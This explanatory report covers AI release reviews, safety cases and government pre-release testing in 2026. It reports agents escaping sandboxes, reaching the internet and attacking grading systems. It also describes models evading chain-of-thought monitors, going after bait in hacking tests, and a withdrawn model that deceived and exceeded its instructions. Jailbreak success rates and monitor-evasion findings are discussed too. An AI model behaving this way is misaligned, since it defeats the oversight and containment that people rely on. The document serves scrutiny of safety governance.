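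Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a nearly 60% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore has further safeguards, including classifiers and stricter limits on accounts that look risky.

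To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and left nearby security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests, because a model that misbehaves in 1% of tasks would still have more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 tasks without misbehaving.

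Heron's company requires that no more than 2% of jailbreak attempts succeed against all its safeguards together. In the first test, 45 of 1,000 succeed, or 4.5%. Engineers retrain a classifier and repeat the attacks, and only five succeed, or 0.5%. But on 1,000 new attacks, 30 succeed, or 3%, so Heron still fails. The gap between 0.5% and 3% shows that the engineers had partly fitted the classifier to the test.

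Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford described the same danger in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He argued that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the cause, so a company needs evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. OpenAI faced this problem after it paused staff use of its long-running model. When the company replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, its new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions. Such replays are a useful check that old failures will not recur, but they cannot reveal new ones. The AI blogger thezvi praised the pause and the new safeguards but argued that a model willing to get around restrictions to finish a task remains fundamentally misaligned.

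### The written report or safety case

OpenAI's staff compile two reports for the Safety Advisory Group. The first gives the results of the capability tests. The second lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the evidence.

A safety case also connects the evidence to a claim. For Heron, the main claim might be that selling it to approved security firms would not meaningfully increase serious cyberattacks. This depends on several smaller claims: the company can identify trustworthy firms, jailbreaks rarely work, monitoring catches those that do, and Heron stays within its instructions. A reviewer can then ask which of these, if false, would invalidate the whole argument.

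With GPT-6 Astra, the answer may be the claim about monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that these results came largely from tests that told the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

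That is a reasonable case for release, but it relies on monitoring and good behaviour being separate protections, and they may not be fully separate. If Astra were misaligned in a way the tests had missed, it would also be harder to catch than Sol. If it had learned to hide misbehaviour, the number of flags would fall even though its behaviour had not improved.

OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Safety cases can also turn into advocacy, since their writers often want the project to go ahead. A reviewer should be suspicious if the section on weaknesses is nearly empty, or if the writers cannot name a result that would have changed their conclusion.

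### The recommendation and the decision

The reviewers' recommendation should follow from the report. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Management is more likely to accept a narrow request than a sweeping one, but the rule could lead the group to ask for one more safeguard when the evidence supports holding the release. A long series of conditional approvals without a single refusal would suggest this, as would recommendations that soften after a conversation with management without new evidence.

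Heron's board also has to consider the result of 300 tests, in which Heron never went beyond its instructions. This gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the company's limit. The board had agreed on the following rules before testing began.

| Adjusted hacking score | Jailbreaks that succeed | Model stays within its instructions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Any rate | Yes | Release with ordinary safeguards |
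| 60% or more | 2% or less | Yes | Release with strong safeguards |
| 60% or more | More than 2% | Yes | Restrict to approved customers |
| Any score | Any rate | No | Hold |

Heron's results are 64%, 3% and yes, so the board recommends restricting it. The company accepts this and offers Heron to 150 security firms whose identity and work it has checked. Choosing trustworthy customers makes up for weak protection against malicious ones, but it would not help if Heron ignored its instructions, because an honest customer could then cause harm by accident. The recommendation in the last row is therefore a hold, whatever the other results.

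OpenAI released Astra on terms between those in the second and third rows. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the public would get the model but only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It accepted that commercial cost, which is some evidence that the review influenced the product.

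A rival's behaviour may also affect the decision. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first establish that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Outsiders can check only the public announcement. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards without one, it has either broken its rule or acted for another reason, which it ought to explain.

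Conditions on a release tend to lapse unless someone is responsible for them, so the decision on Heron names a manager for each condition and expires after 60 days. Before opening Heron to everyone, the company has to bring the jailbreak success rate below 2% on attacks its engineers have not seen.

### The record

OpenAI documents the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. For major releases, it promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk area and its reasons for releasing the model. It may leave out details to protect safety or its intellectual property.

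The record should identify the exact version of the model that the testers used. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, and a small change can undo a safeguard, so the tests may not apply if the released version differs from the one in the record. A record also loses much of its value if someone writes it after the launch, when the outcome is known. File dates will usually show whether it was written late.

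The company also has to update the record as the product changes. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a dated list of changes, so readers can see what the company added after the release. If a company replaces the document without noting the changes, readers can't tell what its reviewers knew when they approved the model.

### Monitoring after release

After release, a model has far more users and tasks than any test can cover. OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools for signs of misalignment and can stop a task automatically. 日本時事新聞 reported that AI agents and staff also review past activity for attempts at cyberattacks, biological misuse and copying of the model. This review lets them connect accounts that each seem harmless alone.

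If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is failing, its framework requires it to reassess whether the protections are sufficient. Any employee can propose that the company make an incident public. If people disagree about the proposal, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

Few alerts may mean that a model is behaving well or that the monitor is missing misbehaviour. A company can tell which by planting known examples and counting how many the monitor catches. If the catch rate falls, the low number of alerts should worry the board.

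Six weeks after Heron's restricted release, one of the security firms builds better tools, and with them Heron solves 61% of the hacking tasks. The nine-point gain is within the board's margin of 12. Without that margin, the company would have classed Heron as below the threshold and sold it to the public, and it would have discovered the mistake when it could no longer choose its customers.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

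OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in 2026. These pauses came before a release decision, but they show whether the company will interrupt valuable work for safety reasons.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and early evidence suggested that Astra might have cyber-critical capabilities. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under new security requirements. It also required monitoring for more of its training and testing. This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

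OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Models inside the company had been running with less protection than the ones it sold. A review that concentrates on the public version of a model can easily miss this difference.

OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to the internet.

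In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that triggered a highest-priority alert if they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If that rule applied here, they far exceeded the limit. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Faster stopping would not have helped if people had spent the two and a half hours deciding what to do. Automatic stopping handles that delay better, and OpenAI now uses it when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

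OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings are a good sign about the testing, but they also suggest that the first round of repairs missed a lot.

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop expensive work after something has gone wrong, but weaker evidence that a review would stop it beforehand. The best example of stopping beforehand is the large training run that OpenAI held back in August, because that run had not yet caused any trouble.

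### Whether a review can stop a valuable product

A delay shows that a company was willing to wait, but not that a bad test result could still have stopped the launch. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has cited the delay of the company's Muse model as proof that a company can pace itself, but staff reportedly found failures in the model in the week it shipped. If the people in charge knew about serious failures and went ahead, they put the launch date ahead of the test results. If they learned of the failures only afterwards, either the extra time had not gone into the right tests or the findings had not reached the people in charge soon enough.

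OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision earlier that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

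People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). This largely explains why the model was both commercially attractive and risky, since a customer who leaves an agent to work alone depends on it to stay within its instructions and report honestly on what it did. Offering the model only to approved customers would not have stopped it from exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work.

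So a company's own tests can stop a valuable product. This also fits OpenAI's promise to slow or stop any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, had made that promise less than three weeks earlier in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

The decision probably did OpenAI little commercial harm, though, because it already had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI also had public reasons to look careful, since it was in the middle of its second training pause and the White House accord on internal controls was due for signing the next day. Safety may well have been the main reason for the decision, but outsiders cannot tell how much these circumstances contributed.

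People outside OpenAI also cannot tell how far the model fell short. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but told the Science Media Centre that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Barez also welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and some way to find out how OpenAI had reached it. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders cannot check whether the next model passed because it was safer or because OpenAI had lowered the pass mark.

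GPT-6 Astra was the most dangerous model OpenAI had ever rated for cyber capability. The company released it on 3 September, 27 days after first determining that it might be critical. Reviewers could approve it with restrictions and extra safeguards instead of choosing between a full release and none. They had no such option with GPT-6.1 Astra, because the fault was in the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's review would face a harder test if a model had the same fault while a rival was ahead and the company had nothing else new to sell.

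## How governments test models before release

US government testers can report dangers they find in an unreleased model, but they cannot stop its release. Other officials have more influence, as the restrictions of June 2026 showed.

### How a test works

A test starts with an agreement between the developer and the testing body. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, CAISI's agreements are voluntary commitments rather than contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time. The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. They also let CAISI test models in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about real threats.

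The developer then gives the testers access to the model, frequently in a version with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described this in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* in May 2026.

Testers want these versions because a refusal can hide an ability. Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented coding agent, gives the government only the version it plans to sell. The testers set Heron 200 hacking tasks. It refuses 150 and solves 26 of the other 50, so it scores 13%. A version that never refuses solves 104 of the 200, or 52%. The higher score is a better estimate of what a criminal could do after getting around the refusals or stealing the weights. Testers also need the commercial version, to find out how hard its safeguards are to get around. In June 2026, Anthropic promised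 the government early access to both its most advanced models and their safeguards.

CAISI focuses on national security. Its testers check whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, whether it can automate cyberattacks, and whether agents built on it could be hard to control at scale. These tests don't cover other risks, such as dangerous medical advice.

The developer decides how much time government testers get. The June 2026 executive order provides for up to 30 days, and the Congressional Research Service warned that a review might be too short to find the risks. A company's own reviewers face deadlines too, but they can follow a model throughout its training, while government testers may first see it shortly before launch.

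The results go to the developer and to officials. Evaluators from several agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The public learns very little about the tests, and the Congressional Research Service noted that CAISI's first agreements did not provide for public transparency about them.

If the testers find a serious problem, they can tell the company and suggest changes. CAISI cannot block the release, demand documents or ask a court to intervene, so the company's review board has to decide what to do about the finding. A careful board would wait for the government's results before making its recommendation and record its reasons for any disagreement. Testers can also take their concerns to officials with more power. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export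 controls, so a company that ignores CAISI's advice may face more risk than it would from CAISI alone.

### From two agreements to five

The Biden administration set up the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the office announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Under the agreements, the office would get access to each company's major new models before and after release.

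The Trump administration renamed the office CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but Tom's Hardware reported that the office's main work stayed much the same. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. The programme's survival under a new president is some evidence that a voluntary arrangement can last, although its terms now depended on what the administration wanted.

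The work became more urgent after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The Next Web reported that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer the model beyond its first group of partners, though it did not yet have a formal process for influencing who could use a model.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft made a parallel agreement in Britain, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. With these agreements, five of the leading American developers had agreed to testing.

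By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. If all came after the August 2024 agreements, that is about two a month. The total shows that CAISI had regular access to models, but it is little help in judging whether the tests made a difference. It would be more useful to know how often testers found a serious problem and how often a developer then changed or delayed a model. CAISI could publish both numbers without revealing anything about the tests themselves.

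In June, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the administration was pressing Meta, the only major American developer that had still not signed an agreement with CAISI. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). In August, the news site Semafor listed Meta among the companies that the White House was about to brief on its new review framework. Meta was evidently part of the discussions by then, but being invited to a briefing does not show that it had signed.

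### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a second route for testing, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has the main technical role. The NSA is the intelligence agency responsible for codebreaking and for protecting sensitive government systems. The order required agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

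Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. This early release is meant to let partners such as companies running critical infrastructure use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers can use it against them.

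The order's 30 days are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have exclusive access. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days. News reports often described the 30 days as a period before public release, including an Associated Press story that AsiaOne published as *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

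The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

The order also gives developers little legal protection. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. But it leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

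### The restrictions of June 2026

The new process was not ready when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, but governments had already tested Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

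The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model through Fable 5.

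Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the government's action had a factual basis.

CAISI's later tests also raise doubts about the order. CAISI examined Fable 5's original and improved safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards the department had treated as inadequate. This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and strong safeguards can still have one serious hole. Even so, a developer cannot assume that doing well in government tests will protect it from an order after launch.

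Anthropic's executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, then negotiated with Lutnick and other officials, Fortune (2026) reported. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. It had much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, but it was for the general public, while Mythos 5's users were few and known to the government. Heron's board made a similar choice when it restricted a model with imperfect safeguards to customers the company had checked.

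When the government lifted the remaining controls, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The executive order had stated explicitly that it did not authorise any requirement for such approval. Lutnick also warned Anthropic that the department could bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

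Before GPT-5.6 launched, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its release. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). On 24 June, Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

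OpenAI's public description was milder. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the company shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. About 20 customers got access at first. The two descriptions differ on who had the final say, and no published procedure existed that could settle the question.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's own review. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some building blocks for an attack, but had not assembled a full working attack on its own. OpenAI still favoured a phased release because tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. The company and the government therefore both wanted some caution, but OpenAI objected to the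 government having a lasting role in deciding who gets access.

The government's role soon grew. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in their restricted cybersecurity programmes. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

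### Whether a company could refuse

A request is voluntary only if a company can refuse it without government punishment. OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary, and it did have commercial reasons to agree, since it thought cooperation was the quickest way to a wide release. The administration lifted the limits the following month.

But OpenAI knew from the export order against Anthropic that refusing could have serious consequences. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web.

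Meta's experience suggests that companies had more freedom to refuse testing than to refuse limits on a launch. Seven weeks after the May agreements, Meta was still outside CAISI's programme, and officials had reportedly pressed it to sign without penalising it. The difference makes some sense, because a company that refuses to limit a launch is defying officials who already think its model is dangerous, whereas officials who request a test do not yet know whether it is.

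The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the executive order's framework as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. OpenAI's case was even less formal, because the framework did not exist yet and the company was responding to a request. The table compares the three official routes that existed on paper by the end of June.

| | CAISI agreement | Executive Order 14409 | Export control letter |
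|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | CAISI | The NSA's director decides which models qualify; several agencies design the framework | The Commerce Department |
| When it applies | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | At any time |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes, and it can withdraw later | Yes, on paper | No |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | It can cut off foreigners, which may force a full shutdown |
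| What the public can see | Who has signed and how many tests CAISI has done | The order, but not the threshold | Mainly what the company discloses |

A request backed by unspoken pressure gives a company less protection than a legal duty would. A law could set the standard, name the official who decides and allow an appeal. A company that has "agreed" to a restriction has no decision to appeal. This is one reason Anthropic, in its June statement, asked for a transparent process set out in law.

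Government requests to restrict a model's release make a company's internal review harder to judge. If a model goes only to selected customers, outsiders may credit the review board with a restriction that officials requested. The board's record should show what it recommended before the government became involved and what changed afterwards.

### The confidential framework of August 2026

The agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. On 4 August, White House staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House decided not to publish the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies taking part would receive the details.

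Semafor had expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments to the White House. They reportedly wanted to continue A/B testing, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups and compares the results, during development without government interference. Microsoft's unreviewed Bing trial in India was also a small test, so the wording of any such exemption matters. If it covered outside users, a company could give the public an untested model and still call it development.

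The framework did not initially cover open-weight models. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding them, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The exemption may have a practical reason, since a developer cannot limit a model to trusted partners after publishing its weights. But the government could still test the model before publication, and early testing matters most for these releases because nobody can reverse them.

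The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the government follows its own rules in its treatment of a model.

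### Testing in the United Kingdom

The British government's AI Security Institute also tests models before release and took part in the work on Fable 5's safeguards. Like CAISI, it relies on developers to cooperate. It has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release.

In September 2026, the institute's access to new models looked uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a new model.

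The British and American testers have similarly weak formal powers, but the American government has far more influence over these companies. CAISI's parent department has already shown it can force an American developer to take a model offline. Britain has no comparable power over a model that runs on American servers. The United States could also cut off British testers even if a company objected. The June order against Anthropic covered any foreign national, inside or outside the country, so its wording included the institute's British staff.

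A second government's tests are still valuable, partly because British testers have no stake in a dispute between Anthropic and Washington. An agreement could make their access more reliable by specifying which models it covers and how long before launch the testers must receive them. It could also let the institute announce that a company had declined to submit a model. Customers would then know that the second check had not taken place, though companies could still refuse to cooperate.

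### Criticisms and replies

The government has good reasons to keep some of its tests secret. Campus Technology pointed out that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could help malicious developers measure and improve their systems. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do well on them.

Neither reason justifies hiding the whole framework. The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can challenge the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposed ways to strengthen the order, argued that people should not have to rely entirely on faith in institutions when verifiable evidence is possible. Axios also noted that American allies outside the process would have to guess how the administration was carrying out the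 policy.

CAISI's size is another concern. The Next Web put CAISI's staff at fewer than 200, while the companies whose models it tests have tens of thousands of researchers. But the testers need to examine only a few dangers, not reproduce all of a company's work, and experts from other agencies can help them. Anthropic has also offered technical staff and computing power for government tests.

That offer would make testing faster, but it would also make the testers more dependent on the company they are testing. Using the company's computers would be safer if the testers wrote their own tests and kept some of them hidden. More staff would not be enough, because the testing methods also have limits. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argued that frontier AI was exposing weaknesses in both today's testing systems and American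 governance.

Recruiting experts is also politically difficult. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left the company and gave up valuable stock to become CAISI's director, but the White House pushed Burns out after four days, reportedly because of the connection to Anthropic. A regulator's ties to a company it tests are a reasonable concern, but banning anyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who understand these models best. Clear rules on selling shares and staying out of decisions about a former employer would address the conflict and still let CAISI hire them.

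Critics also object that CAISI's testing has no basis in statute. A company that found a dangerous ability in its own model could legally release it without submitting it for testing. A future administration could end the programme without a vote in Congress. Supporters can reply that voluntary agreements brought in five major developers in less than two years, and that NIST kept the terms flexible so that testers could respond to new models. The think tank IAPS welcomed the executive order as the beginning of institutions the country would need as AI advanced.

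Those arguments support starting with voluntary testing better than they support relying on it permanently. Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models for testing and leave the technical details to CAISI. The Congressional Research Service has listed federal testing requirements as an option, and one bill before Congress would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment.

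The charge of political favouritism is harder to assess. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model, without a law, a process or oversight. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, had publicly criticised Anthropic's chief executive for alarming Washington about Mythos.

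Some evidence suggests that the government was not simply trying to punish Anthropic. OpenAI faced restrictions within two weeks, and the government restored both of Anthropic's models by the beginning of July. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own. The difference may reflect the timing and the reported jailbreak rather than politics. The government has not published the standard it applied to either company, so outsiders cannot tell, and even an official who acted fairly would struggle to prove that politics played no part.

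Fortune reported that smaller developers complain the system gives large companies an advantage. The largest companies saw the framework early and commented on it, while others did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. A trusted partner also gets to use a powerful model before its competitors, which could be very valuable to a security firm.

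The large companies also bear most of the burden, since their models are the most likely to qualify and face delay. A high threshold would exempt most small developers. But a small developer that has never seen the threshold cannot plan around it, and may not learn that its model qualifies until it asks, possibly after it has promised customers a launch date. The government could reduce this disadvantage by giving every developer the same briefing on request and setting itself a deadline for saying whether a model is covered.

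## How governments could be involved earlier, during training and internal use

Government testers usually see a model shortly before its release. By then the company's staff may have used it for months, and it may have helped to build its successor. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks that now emerge during development. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements on developers, but others do, and their proposals would involve governments at several earlier points.

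### Why a check at release can come too late

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing. In several, agents escaped their test environments and entered or attacked other organisations' computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the worst case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, the company he runs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, adds that agents had accessed government systems.

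The worst case hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that more capable agents that misbehave as badly could take over computers across the whole internet within six to twelve months. That is a guess by the head of a competing company. But a release check cannot prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it.

An unreleased model can also affect the models that come after it. In November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence of this speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, warned that untrustworthy agents doing this work could poison the training data of future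 models or leave holes in the software meant to contain them. A government that tested only the finished successor would have to find such damage without having been told to look for it.

Some models may never reach a release review. The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI includes whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The Axios report drew on more than two dozen sources. If a company did keep its frontier models internal, a government that waited for a release would never test the company's most capable model.

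### The gap between internal and public models

The best evidence on how far ahead internal models are comes from METR, which had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

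METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts Anthropic's internal and public models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to calculate the gap between Anthropic's best internal model and its best public one for each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 points after allowing for the period when Fable 5 was offline.

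Brinton calculated the 5-point figure from METR's data, and it covers only one company. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so a smaller team may well have had access earlier.

Most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Mythos in late February. Anthropic announced Mythos in April for a small group of partners. The public did not get a comparable model until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, more than three months after staff had access to Mythos.

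The gap will probably grow. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the speed, a three-month delay covers twice as much progress. Patel also expects the delay to lengthen, because preparing a public product takes a lot of work that doesn't help a company build its next model. Companies do have a reason to release sooner, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. Patel thinks this will matter less to a company that expects to make far more money by reaching superintelligence first.

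### What exists and what people have proposed

The table compares the arrangements in force in December 2026 with the main proposals.

| Point of entry | What exists | What the proposals would add |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Notice to the European Commission; no federal requirement in the United States | A risk assessment for every frontier training run |
| Throughout development | Evaluators inside Anthropic, by the company's choice | Evaluators inside every frontier company, by law |
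| When internal use begins | Summaries of companies' own risk assessments, sent to California | A required assessment of each new frontier model |
| When AI does research | METR's study of Anthropic, with redactions | Required disclosure by all frontier companies |
| Before a model helps build the next | A 14-day wait at Anthropic, by the company's choice | A legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
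| When training looks dangerous | The company can stop; US and British law give officials no specific power to | A government power to block training |

None of the American proposals is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

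### Notice before a large training run

A notice rule requires a company to tell the government before it trains a model above a certain size. President Biden's 2023 order would have made American developers report their training plans, but the government never finalised the reporting rule.

The EU's AI Act comes close to such a requirement. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the main American threshold of 2023. The duty applies to companies that put their models on the European market, so it may not cover a model meant only for internal use.

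In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by outside experts for any model above a computing threshold. Under his November proposals, as Stanton reported them, a company would complete a risk assessment every time it began training a frontier model and share the sensitive parts with independent evaluators or regulators.

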